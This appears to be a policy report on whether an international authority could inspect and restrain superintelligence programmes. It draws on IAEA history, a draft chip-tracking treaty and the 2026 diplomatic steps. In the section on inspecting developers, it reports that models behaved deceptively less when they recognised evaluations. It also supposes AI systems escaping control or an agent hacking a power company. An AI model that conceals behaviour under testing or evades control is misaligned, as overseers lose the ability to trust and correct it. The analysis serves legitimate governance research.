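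### What the agency could not compel

On 12 June 2025 the board found that Iran had failed to meet its obligations. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States followed on 22 June. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and in July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. Iran and the agency agreed in September on how to resume inspections, but Iran cancelled that agreement in November. A second war began in February 2026.

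According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the agency estimated that just before the first attacks Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, or about ten significant quantities. Its inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of this. By June 2026 the agency could no longer say how much there was or where it was. Satellite pictures showed regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex where Iran had stored such material, but inspectors could not go in. The agency also did not know exactly where Iran's newest declared enrichment plant was.

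In September 2026 the board referred Iran to the Security Council, for the first time in 20 years (Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). Russia and China voted against discussing the matter and lost, because no state can veto a decision about the agenda. Either of them can still veto new sanctions. According to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*, both countries joined Iran in November to say that full inspections must wait until the attacks and threats end. Inspectors can still visit only the power station at Bushehr.

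The agency found Iran's undeclared sites, measured its uranium stock closely and reported the breach, but it could not make Iran readmit its inspectors. The bombing meant to stop the programme also ended the agency's knowledge of the uranium. The agency had faced the same problem earlier with North Korea, which left the NPT in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later, and where the agency has been unable to carry out any checks since April 2009 (Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024(2) IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* (2024)).

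The five nuclear powers that the NPT recognises (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) choose which facilities to offer for inspection and can withdraw material from it, as Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* explains. For AI, this is the most important gap in the IAEA's powers, and the agency's founders intended it. Nuclear inspection was designed to stop other countries from catching up with these five. An authority over superintelligence would have to inspect the United States and China first, and the IAEA has never had that kind of access to either.

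### From uranium to chips

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many discuss an "IAEA for AI", but most of those also stress its limits. Software is harder to monitor than uranium, AI changes faster than institutions do, private companies dominate the field, and governments do not agree about the danger as they did after Hiroshima. Hatz argues that the comparison is still useful, because learning that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself a lesson. Some parts of the nuclear system carry over much better than others.

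| | Nuclear inspection | AI inspection |
|---|---|---|
| What inspectors count | Uranium and plutonium, by weight | Chips, by serial number |
| Where it comes from | Mines and plants in many countries | A handful of companies |
| Signs of misuse | High enrichment, radioactive traces | Power use, network traffic, records of work |
| Can a thief copy the product? | No | Yes, if it is a model's weights |
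| Who has the expertise | Mostly governments and firms they license | Mostly private companies |

Chips are in some ways easier to control than uranium. Inspectors can count them exactly, which leaves no margin of error to exploit. Scher and colleagues point out that Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips and that TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes around 90% of the most advanced processors in them. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines that print the finest circuits. But hidden chips are harder to detect because they give off no radiation, and many chips are already missing from the records. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million of Nvidia's H100 chips into China.

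Inspectors would have to monitor what AI chips do as well as find them, because the same chip can answer customers' questions in the morning and train a new model in the afternoon. Uranium is easier to inspect because its enrichment level is a clear sign of its purpose. Most power stations need enrichment below 5%, while a bomb needs about 90%. Hatz cites a study of the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles which concludes that verification depends on telling permitted and forbidden systems apart. Slow cables would be one way to create such a difference between data centres. With present methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than answering questions does, so slow cables could let a data centre serve its customers while making large-scale training impractical.

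Unlike nuclear material, model weights can be copied. Stealing 25 kg of uranium leaves a gap in the accounts, while copying a model's weights leaves the original in place. Once weights are public, confiscating the chips that produced them achieves little. Algorithms spread even more easily, because researchers can remember them.

Companies also know more than any inspectorate would. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and a supervisor would have to recruit largely from the same group. Its inspectors would see code that is commercially valuable and that governments consider a strategic asset. One study in the review found that the United States could share complicated nuclear safety technology only where trust was high, because each side risked revealing sensitive information.

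The review also covers a more hopeful analysis of arms control, which argues that verification for AI could become about as manageable as it has been for nuclear weapons, provided governments focus on chips and develop the technical methods in advance.

### A treaty written out in full

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft agreement that focuses on chips. They want a prohibition, so their limits are much stricter than a licensing system would need, but their inspection arrangements could work for either.

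An executive council would run the agreement. It would start with two members, the United States and China, and could act only if all its members agreed. A technical body under the council would track chips, review training runs and propose changes to the rules. The body's director-general could change the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

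The main limits count the operations used in training:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | The developer reports it in advance, uses only approved techniques, and gets written permission from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited, except for uses the technical body considers safe, such as medical technology |
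| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ | Prohibited |

These limits are low enough that developers could not legally repeat some of the training they have already done. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. The limits were set low because nobody knows what scale is dangerous, and because better methods will produce more capable models from the same amount of computation.

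Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be kept in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would be affected. Each country would have 120 days to find these clusters and register every chip in them, and would update the register at least every 90 days. It would give two weeks' notice before moving chips, and would keep broken ones in the register until inspectors had certified their destruction. Companies could still own their chips and use them for permitted work. Inspectors would monitor the chips with cameras and power meters, and could rerun some of the declared work to check that the operator had described it honestly.

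The technical body would also follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. Countries outside the agreement could not normally buy them, which would give those countries a reason to join. The agreement would also restrict research into more efficient training. To enforce this, officials would interview researchers and track where they worked, and member states would offer asylum to whistleblowers.

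If someone suspected a secret site, the council could order a challenge inspection. The host country would have to open the site within 24 hours, and in the meantime officials could search people and vehicles leaving it. No country would face more than 20 such inspections a year.

The draft has a serious weakness in requiring the whole council to agree to a challenge inspection, because the United States and China could each veto an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for this procedure, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. Even so, no member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. The draft would leave the United States and China to rely on their own intelligence services, which can raise a suspicion about a closed building but often cannot confirm it or rule it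 out. Barring the suspected state from the vote would remove the veto, but it might also deter both countries from signing.

### Fixed limits and better algorithms

The limit on chips is meant to support the limit on training. Under the draft's assumptions, an H100 does about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. The largest cluster that could stay off the register has 16 of them, so it does about 1.58 × 10¹⁶. To reach the training limit it would need

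10²⁴ / (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds,

which is 731 days, or two years. Larger clusters are much faster, and an appendix to the draft sets out when the authorities should have found them:

| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Registered by |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

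For all but the largest clusters, the authorities would find the chips by about the time their owner could finish a forbidden run. The schedule is more realistic than the 120 days in the treaty text, because small clusters are hard to find. Sixteen H100s use about as much electricity as a few kettles. The largest data centres are easy to find, but they could reach the limit more than 200 times in a month. Inspectors would have to monitor these data centres continuously, since monthly visits like those made to nuclear sites would be useless.

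These times assume that training methods stay the same. If efficiency keeps tripling each year, the rate that Scher and colleagues also cite, then after n years the 16-chip cluster needs only 731/3ⁿ days to match what 10²⁴ operations can achieve now. A factor of ten is a guess at what might happen if AI sped up research:

| Years from now | Efficiency triples each year | Efficiency rises tenfold each year |
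|---|---|---|
| 0 | 731 days | 731 days |
| 1 | 244 days | 73 days |
| 2 | 81 days | 7 days |
| 3 | 27 days | 18 hours |
| 4 | 9 days | 2 hours |
| 5 | 3 days | 11 minutes |

A model at today's limit is not a superintelligence, and companies have already trained much larger ones, so these times do not predict when a disaster would happen. A run of 10²⁶ operations, the FRONTIER Act's threshold, is a better guide to recent large models. The 16-chip cluster would need 200 years to complete such a run today. After a little over four years of threefold gains a year, or two years of tenfold gains a year, the cluster could match it in two years.

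The technical body could respond by lowering the limits, but it would then have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips. If training became three times more efficient each year, then after three years a single H100 chip could train a model equivalent to one at today's limit in about 14 months. After five years, it could do so in under seven weeks. The authors expect that home computers would eventually become dangerous if the trend continued, and they doubt whether anyone could monitor those or should want to, so they propose restricting research. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, is thought to have saved about two years' worth of computation by itself.

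Compute limits could probably work for a few years. How long they last depends on how much the supervisor can slow research, which is much harder to inspect than data centres.

### What inspectors would need to see inside a developer

Compute is only a proxy for what a model can do. Scher and colleagues would rather limit capability directly, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. A supervisor would therefore need all of a developer's test results as well as its chip records, because a company that picks which results to hand over can make almost any model look safe.

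Outside evaluators can already measure much of what a finished model does. Getting a model to break into a computer shows that it can, but a failed attempt is weaker evidence that it can't, since a better prompt or more time might have succeeded. Models can also recognise tests, so a good result may partly reflect the model's awareness of the test. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a British evaluation company, found that models acted deceptively less often when they realised they were being evaluated.

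Evaluators are better at explaining incidents after they happen, as METR and Redwood Research did for part of the attack on Hugging Face. A supervisor would need the original logs and the right to search them for incidents the company had not noticed, because a duty to report known incidents would not cover those.

The use of AI to build AI may be the hardest thing to supervise. An inspector would want to know which models write a company's code, which choose its experiments, how carefully people check the work, and whether each generation is arriving faster than the last. Chip monitoring would reveal little of this. A model doing research is running, not training, and the draft agreement allows companies to run existing models. The August 2025 draft said that existing models were not obviously able to speed up AI development much by running alone, and that monitoring would become harder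 if that changed. Coding agents have since taken on a large part of AI engineering, so that assumption already looks doubtful.

People working inside the company could close some of the gap. The draft provides for embedded auditors in high-risk organisations, much like the embedded evaluators that Anthropic has promised to admit. With access to internal records, they could check, for example, whether Anthropic keeps to its 14-day wait. But even with full access, which laboratories have not yet given, no evaluator could certify that a system much more capable than people was safe, because no accepted test for that exists. A supervisor could use present methods to enforce rules about security, reporting and waiting periods, but its decision to let a superintelligence programme proceed would still rest largely on judgement.

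### Whether the penalties would deter a leading state

Suppose a state would gain G from a secret project that succeeded, and would suffer a penalty S if others caught it in time. If they would catch it with probability d, cheating does not pay as long as

d × S > (1 − d) × G.

To deter a government from cheating, the penalty has to be a quarter as large as the gain from cheating if inspectors catch four cheats in five, equal to it if they catch one in two, and four times as large if they catch one in five. A government that expected superintelligence to bring lasting dominance would value that gain so highly that few penalties could match it. A government that expected to lose control of the system would have little to gain by cheating and might not need the threat of a penalty.

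Scher and colleagues would respond to a violation first with closer monitoring and the surrender of AI hardware, then with economic sanctions, frozen assets and visa bans. Cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes would be a last resort. The council would again have to agree before it could find a violation, so China or the United States could presumably block a finding against itself.

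Losing access to chips would be a severe penalty for most countries, because they cannot make their own. It would be a weaker threat to China, which has lived with American restrictions since 2022 and is building its own chip industry. The United States depends on Taiwan and the Netherlands for manufacturing, but both depend on American protection or technology. A cut-off would also work slowly, because the AI chips a state already had would stay useful for a few years, and a state close to superintelligence might need only a few months to reach it.

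Trade sanctions have a mixed record even against states much weaker than the United States or China. They did not stop North Korea, one of the poorest countries in the world, from building nuclear weapons. Iran did accept limits on its nuclear programme in 2015 in return for relief from sanctions, which suggests that they can be useful in bargaining. Sanctions on the United States or China would hurt the countries that imposed them, perhaps badly, and either country could veto sanctions proposed in the Security Council. Neither would be likely to give up a project it considered decisive to protect its exports.

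The draft would let any member use necessary and proportionate force against a project if credible evidence showed that it was aimed at superintelligence. The target and its allies would be bound not to treat this as aggression. A nuclear power seems unlikely to keep that promise while missiles were hitting its data centres, so the threat is close to deterrence by sabotage, with rules added. Bombing can also make inspection harder. After the bombing in Iran, inspectors lost track of material they had previously measured. The problem could be worse with AI, because destroying a data centre does not destroy copies of the weights stored elsewhere.

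A state could also try to leave the agreement. It would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable all its large chip clusters before leaving. A government leaving to build superintelligence would have no reason to comply, and the other members would again have to rely on sanctions and force.

The most promising penalty for a leading state may be to disable its chips, which it could not veto and which would not require anyone to risk a war. Scher and colleagues mention two ways to do this, though their draft includes neither. American and Chinese officials could install shut-off switches in each other's chip clusters, or new chips could stop working unless several countries kept renewing their licences. A state that expelled the inspectors would then lose most of its computing power at once, before it could finish a large training run.

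Current chips are not secure enough for such a system. The paper estimates that mechanisms able to resist a capable government would take another two to five years to develop, and older chips would then need refitting. The system would not affect hidden chips. A government could also use the system for blackmail, as with the switches in MacAskill's plan. The United States would have to give China the power to shut down American data centres that banks, hospitals and perhaps the armed forces had come to rely on, and China would have to give the United States the same power over Chinese data centres.

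## Whether rival states would accept supervision

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed that an international authority run every dangerous nuclear plant in the world, including the American ones. The proposal was never adopted, but it is the closest precedent for what supporters of oversight now ask of the United States and China.

### The atomic plan of 1946

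In January 1946 the UN General Assembly passed its first resolution, which created a commission to find a way to limit atomic energy to peaceful uses. The commission's 12 members were the countries then on the Security Council plus Canada. Dean Acheson, the US under-secretary of state, led the committee that prepared the American position. He relied on a panel of advisers under David Lilienthal, who ran a federal agency that built dams and power stations. Robert Oppenheimer supplied many of the panel's ideas.

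The Acheson-Lilienthal report of March 1946 argued that inspection alone would fail. If countries owned reactors and enrichment plants, inspectors would have to work out what each government intended to do with the material. The report proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and run the dangerous plants itself, while countries did safer work under licence. Any national enrichment plant would then break the rules, so inspectors would not need to establish its purpose. MacAskill's plan for a joint AI project follows similar reasoning, since it combines shared development with controls on frontier training elsewhere.

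The authority would spread its plants across several countries. A government could seize those on its own territory, but its rivals would have plants too. The report set out no punishments. Acheson thought that if a great power broke the agreement, the others would face the prospect of war whatever the treaty said.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan, and Baruch changed it before doing so on 14 June. He wanted guaranteed punishment for violators and for the permanent members of the Security Council to give up their power to veto it. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the system of control was working.

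Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, responded five days later by proposing the opposite order. States would first sign a convention banning atomic weapons and destroy all stocks within three months, although only the United States had any. Committees would discuss how to enforce the ban, and the veto would stay.

The United States tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll in July, while the delegates were still negotiating. On 25 December Soviet physicists started their first reactor, in Moscow. Five days later the commission approved a report along the lines of Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not work without the Soviet Union, so the vote did not resolve the dispute. The talks continued until 1949, the year the Soviet Union tested its first bomb.

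### Who goes first, and who can be outvoted

Each side wanted the other to give something up first. Suppose that a working agreement is worth V to a state, and that the state loses c if it takes a step and its rival does not follow. If it expects the rival to follow with probability r, the step pays when

r × V > (1 − r) × c.

Suppose a state would gain 50 (V) from a successful agreement but has to risk 100 all at once. It would need to be more than about 67% confident that its rival will comply. If it could split the risk into ten steps of 10, it would need only about 17% confidence to take the first step, ignoring the chance that the agreement breaks down later.

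Baruch's plan had stages, but an early one was a survey of the world's uranium, so the Soviet Union would have opened its territory while the United States still had its bombs. Gromyko's plan would have disarmed the United States before anyone had agreed how to check what the Soviet Union was building. A country can scrap weapons a few at a time, but once foreigners have mapped its mines and factories, it can't undo the disclosure. Soviet generals could reasonably fear that the United States would use such a map to choose targets.

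Rival states could introduce some parts of AI supervision gradually, but not others. Two governments could start by admitting inspectors to a twentieth of their data centres, and add more as each saw the other comply. They could not disclose training methods this way, because neither could take back what an inspector had learned from reading its code. This is a good reason to start by supervising chips.

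The Soviet government also expected to lose every vote, because its only reliable ally on the commission was Poland. The authority would have decided where to build reactors, and therefore how much nuclear power each country received. Baruch's rule against vetoes would have let the same majority punish the Soviet Union. Acheson later thought that the rule added nothing useful and made Soviet acceptance almost impossible.

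Unlike Baruch's plan, the draft AI agreement by Scher and colleagues gives the United States and China a veto, even over inspections, which would make it easier for both countries to sign. A compromise would let them veto penalties but not inspections. A state that cheated might then go unpunished, but the others would at least know what it had done.

It is hard to tell whether the 1946 plan failed because of its terms or because neither government would have accepted any plan. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered an urgent programme to build a bomb, and his spies had told him a great deal about American methods. Truman told Baruch not to give up American bombs until the United States was sure that nobody else could make them.

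In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe (2021) studied the negotiations for lessons about AI and similar technologies. They found that radical schemes for international control can win broad support when a technology threatens everyone's survival, but that this support can be weak or cynical. Secrecy probably made agreement harder. Public opinion could push governments towards cooperation, but the public knew little and officials could manipulate it. Scientists had great influence when they understood politics. Zaidi and Dafoe also found that governments mostly improvised and seldom followed a grand strategy. This should worry anyone whose plan for AI needs several countries to take difficult steps in the right order.

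### What has changed since 1946

A superintelligence might escape from the country that builds it, so a government could want limits on its own programme as well as its rival's. Truman and Stalin had no such reason for restraint, because an atomic bomb does not escape. However, this reason applies only to leaders who believe that loss of control is a real danger. Leaders today have much less evidence of that danger than their predecessors had of the bomb's, because people had seen photographs of Hiroshima by 1946 and nobody has yet seen a superintelligence.

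In 1946 the US government also owned all the important nuclear plants in the country and could offer them to an international authority without asking shareholders. Private companies now own the leading AI models and already earn large sums from them. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports that after the Shenzhen summit in November 2026, President Trump said he was open to reasonable rules, but not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". But the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have asked governments for common rules, and their support would make it easier for a president to agree to them.

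Rival powers have also accepted foreign inspectors since then. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia and checked what left its gates, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a factory in Utah. Inspectors at a data centre could similarly record every chip entering or leaving the building without learning how the owner trained its models.

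The missile treaty came more than 40 years after Baruch's speech, and only after Mikhail Gorbachev had decided he wanted disarmament. It also covered weapons that both sides already had in large numbers, so neither had to give up a chance of winning. The United States left the treaty in 2019. Inspections under New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, stopped in 2020 and never resumed, and that treaty expired in February 2026.

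### What the leading state would gain

MacAskill's reasons for the United States to join an international project include shared costs, a secure supply of chips and safety from rivals. The cost argument gives little support for supervision without a joint project, because American companies would still pay for their own models and inspections would add to the expense.

Sharing the cost is not clearly a good deal, even in a joint project. Under MacAskill's plan, countries in good standing would receive 10% of the equity free. If the other owners paid in proportion to their shares, the United States would pay about 58% of the cost for 52% of the equity. It would save 42% of the cost but give up 48% of the proceeds. This makes sense if Americans cannot raise the money alone, or if they want others to share the loss if the project fails, but it makes much less sense to a government that expects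 to win.

The supply of chips gives other countries more influence. The Netherlands could stop exporting its chipmaking machines, which need German optics. But the United States could retaliate by withholding the machines' light sources, which come from a factory in San Diego. The Dutch would therefore find it easier to bargain by promising reliable supply than by threatening to cut it off.

Safety from rivals is the best of the three reasons to accept supervision. A rule that bound both sides would let the leader take more care without falling behind, as in the race model. Supervision could also spare the United States from having to guard against a secret Chinese programme that may not exist. In return, the United States would have to let inspectors into its laboratories, and officials who believe their country is far ahead may see no need for that.

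China would enter the same agreement behind the United States, so a rule that slowed both countries equally could leave it permanently second, much as Baruch's plan would have left the United States as the only country that had ever built a bomb. In return for signing, China would probably want a share of the benefits, a real say in decisions and relief from US restrictions on chips. The United States would find those restrictions especially hard to ease, because they are its main way of keeping its lead.

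Other countries have less to withhold, but European governments can close their markets to a developer that refuses inspection. The United Arab Emirates is building large data centres with American companies and could make inspection a condition of using them. Countries could also give developers a commercial reason to accept supervision by offering electricity, sites and customers to those that do.

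### Would a shock change the calculation?

A disaster might change governments' minds faster than any argument. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggested that rapid progress towards global governance may become politically possible only in a crisis, once the consequences of doing nothing are too serious to ignore.

History gives this view some support. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 frightened both superpowers, and within ten months they had agreed on a direct communications link and a partial ban on nuclear tests. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968. But the Baruch Plan failed even though it came less than a year after Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The launch of the first Soviet satellite in 1957 was a different kind of shock, and the United States responded by racing harder.

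In the earlier example, a country that keeps half the benefit gains by building at any risk below about 53%. An accident that raised its estimate of the risk from 10% to 30% would alarm its citizens, but building would still be in its selfish interest. That might change if the accident also persuaded its leaders that they would get less than half the benefit, because the 53% limit would then fall.

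The effect of a shock also depends on whom people blame. If a company admits that its own system escaped, both governments can learn the same lesson. If an attack has no clear author, each may suspect the other. Frudd reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has already described Chinese models as dangerous and linked them to AI-based attacks. Waiting for a crisis is also risky because the first serious loss of control could be irreversible. To make good use of a smaller crisis, governments would need a draft agreement and trained inspectors before it happened.

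### What Washington and Beijing want

Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the United States would call AI "super intelligence" and promised not to stifle it. *Donald Trump is trying to rename AI*, an opinion piece in The Indian Express, criticised both the name and the promise. VOA reports that he has since said his country opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology. He sounded more flexible after meeting Xi Jinping in November. Frudd quotes him as saying that the two leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and would work on them together, but also that "whoever wins SI wins".

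These remarks are less contradictory than they sound. Trump seems to object mainly to rules from a global body and to rules that would make American companies lose their lead. On competition, Bessent told CNBC that the United States "must stay ahead". But Trump has not ruled out a limited bargain with China. A council of two would therefore have a better chance with his administration than a new UN agency, although nothing he has said suggests that he would let Chinese officials into an American laboratory.

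The Chinese government's formal position is closer to what supporters of oversight ask for. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 backed talks within the UN on an international institution to govern AI, and called for people to keep control of the technology. It also stressed national sovereignty and opposed exclusive groups that hold back other countries. In 2025 China proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, but neither this proposal nor the initiative gives foreign inspectors the right to enter Chinese laboratories.

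In *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025) argue for a framework centred on the UN. They led this work for the World Internet Conference, a body based in China. It is not a statement of government policy, but many of the contributors came from Chinese companies and state research institutes. They argue that every country is exposed to the risks and none can contain them alone. They also criticise export controls as zero-sum thinking that makes governments less willing to cooperate.

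China benefits from supporting the UN in this way because it could expect more support in a body where every country has a vote than in a club of American allies. The Soviet Union was in the opposite position in 1946. Each power has favoured the forum where it expected to win, and the United States, which was confident of its UN majority in 1946, is now wary of the UN.

### The steps of 2026

Governments took five notable steps in the last four months of 2026, but none of them created an authority that could inspect or stop a superintelligence programme.

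| Step | Who agreed | Does it bind? | Can outsiders inspect? | Can anyone stop a programme? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call for control of frontier models, 21 September | Leaders from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission | No | No, but the leaders ask companies to give evaluators access | No |
| US-China dialogue and incident channel, 25 September | The United States and China | They have published no binding duties | No | No |
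| Paris declaration, 9 November | Finland, other governments, researchers and AI companies | No, it is a pledge | No, but signatories promise to test models | No |
| Shenzhen understanding, 19 November | Trump and Xi, by Bessent's account | It is not in writing | No | No |
| Manchester Compact, 30 November | Britain has proposed it | Not yet an agreement | Britain wants independent experts to assess how companies manage risk | Britain has proposed no such power |

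In September, Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) at the UN. It carries the names of leaders representing 20 countries and the European Commission. They want companies to test models before release and admit independent evaluators, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, make verification possible and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

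The proposed institution could convene states after a model crosses a threshold, but it could not halt a dangerous programme. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the call does not set any thresholds, create a UN agency or impose a global testing regime. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, supported exploring such an institution, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026).

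InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026) reports that the organisers of the 22-country call for oversight deliberately did not ask for a slowdown or a pause. Alexander Stubb, Finland's president, personally prefers a body like the IAEA within the UN, but he left its form open because some governments distrust the UN. He hopes that the United States and China will eventually join. Neither has signed, nor have Britain, France and India. MacAskill wanted the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea as founders because of their importance to chipmaking, but only the first two signed.

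In 2023 the United States and China both joined 26 other countries in the Bletchley Declaration, which recognised the possibility of catastrophic harm from the most capable models. The governments agreed that such risks were "best addressed through international cooperation", according to the UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), but they did not ask for inspections or a new institution. The 2026 call raised the possibility of both, but without the United States and China, the two countries that matter most.

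### A hotline and an unwritten understanding

The United States and China made their own arrangement four days after the September call. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House described a forum on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for serious incidents. Berkowitz notes that it was unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side would tell the other. In mid-November the governments had still not said who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert, according to *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026).

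Bessent gave the fullest American account on 10 November, before the Shenzhen meeting. According to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the United States and China to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, keep human judgement in command and avoid misunderstandings. EconoTimes notes that China's public summary did not list testing or human control. The same article cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

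Suppose an agent from an American laboratory broke into a Chinese power company during a test. A prompt explanation through a working channel between Washington and Beijing might stop Beijing from treating the break-in as an act of war. But the US government would first have to hear about it from the laboratory, and OpenAI took weeks to tell Australia about the Medicare breach. The channel also leaves out every other country, so Australia would have learned nothing through it.

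Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions that use AI. According to the Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he explained that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", and said that competition between the countries would continue regardless.

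VOA points out that no written statement from the talks contained Trump and Xi's agreement that humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions. Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026) reports that the two presidents also met Vladimir Putin that day, and that all three signed up to a joint declaration that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Trump and Xi were willing to put a principle on nuclear war in writing, but left the one on AI to an interview.

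The Shenzhen understanding could still reduce the risk of an accidental war if both armed forces followed it. However, it does not define a major operation or specify how much a person must do. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a machine's recommendation is involved in the decision but has little control over it. The two sides have not arranged to check each other's compliance. The understanding also covers only the military use of AI, not the development of superintelligence.

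The Paris declaration brought companies into the discussion. *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that governments, researchers and some of the largest AI companies promised to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and share warnings about serious incidents. Companies can act on such promises faster than governments can write a treaty, but they can also abandon them when a rival gets ahead.

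### Britain's proposed compact

Andy Burnham, Britain's prime minister, proposed the Manchester Compact to a parliamentary committee on 30 November. Britain holds the 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China. Burnham wants G20 leaders to agree on the compact when they meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027.

Andy Burnham's proposal calls for people to keep control of AI systems and be able to intervene, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. It also calls for developers to disclose risks and report incidents, for independent experts to assess how well companies manage those risks, and for the public to benefit from the technology, for example through medicine. The British plan aims to set internationally agreed limits on acceptable risk, not to stop development, according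 to Al Bayan's *العالم أمام نقطة تحول.. بريطانيا تسعى لكبح تطور الذكاء الاصطناعي*.

Burnham relied on a letter from the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models. Its experts wrote that current safety techniques had significant limitations and that there was "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems". They also thought AI that improves itself without people had "come a lot closer in recent months". The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that they were "highly uncertain" but believed capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

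The letter is more useful evidence than another warning from a company, because it comes from people who test models and do not sell them. It is still a judgement about where the technology is heading, and they admit how little they know. If no reliable safety test exists, governments have good reason to want the power to stop a programme, but their inspectors will have trouble deciding when to use it.

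The institute planned to publish proposed technical standards before G20 leaders meet in Miami in December 2026, where Trump hands over the G20 presidency. According to enikos.gr's summary of Politico reporting, the organisers do not expect a separate session on AI, and the war in Ukraine will probably dominate the summit. British officials intend to raise the four principles privately. A former British negotiator expects detailed talks to start only in 2027.

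That timetable is hard to reconcile with Burnham's warning that November 2027 would be too late to agree on safeguards. If training efficiency keeps tripling each year, a computing limit that negotiators draft this December will, by the time leaders approve it, allow models that would have needed three times as much computing power when it was drafted. Politico's sources describe a two-stage plan that would begin with standards that AI companies would largely police themselves. A formal global agreement would come later and would probably meet resistance from the United States, China or both.

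### Starting without the great powers

Some supporters of oversight think middle powers, influential countries without a frontier AI programme of comparable size, should begin anyway. A senior figure quoted by Politico compares the British approach to a "coalition of the willing". Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) says that interest in such cooperation is growing and that Britain should encourage it.

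Members of a coalition could pool their testing experts, require the same incident reports and agree in advance to shut out any developer that refuses inspection, all without permission from the United States or China. Agreeing to shut out such developers would give small countries some of the bargaining power that Australia lacked after the Medicare breach. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) goes further on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, which he runs. He wants every country to license AI companies before they develop systems, make executives criminally liable for serious harm and exclude companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements.

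The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is an encouraging example. Its members restricted trade in ozone-destroying chemicals with countries that stayed outside, which made joining more attractive, and eventually every UN member joined. But the United States supported that treaty from the start and its companies were developing substitutes for the chemicals, whereas nobody has a substitute for superintelligence that would satisfy a government set on building it.

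The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines shows how an agreement can weaken when great powers stay out of it. More than 160 countries joined without the United States, Russia or China, and the use and trade of mines fell sharply for years. After Russia invaded Ukraine, several of Russia's neighbours decided they needed mines again. Finland, Estonia and Latvia, whose leaders all signed the September call on AI, are among the countries that have since left the treaty.

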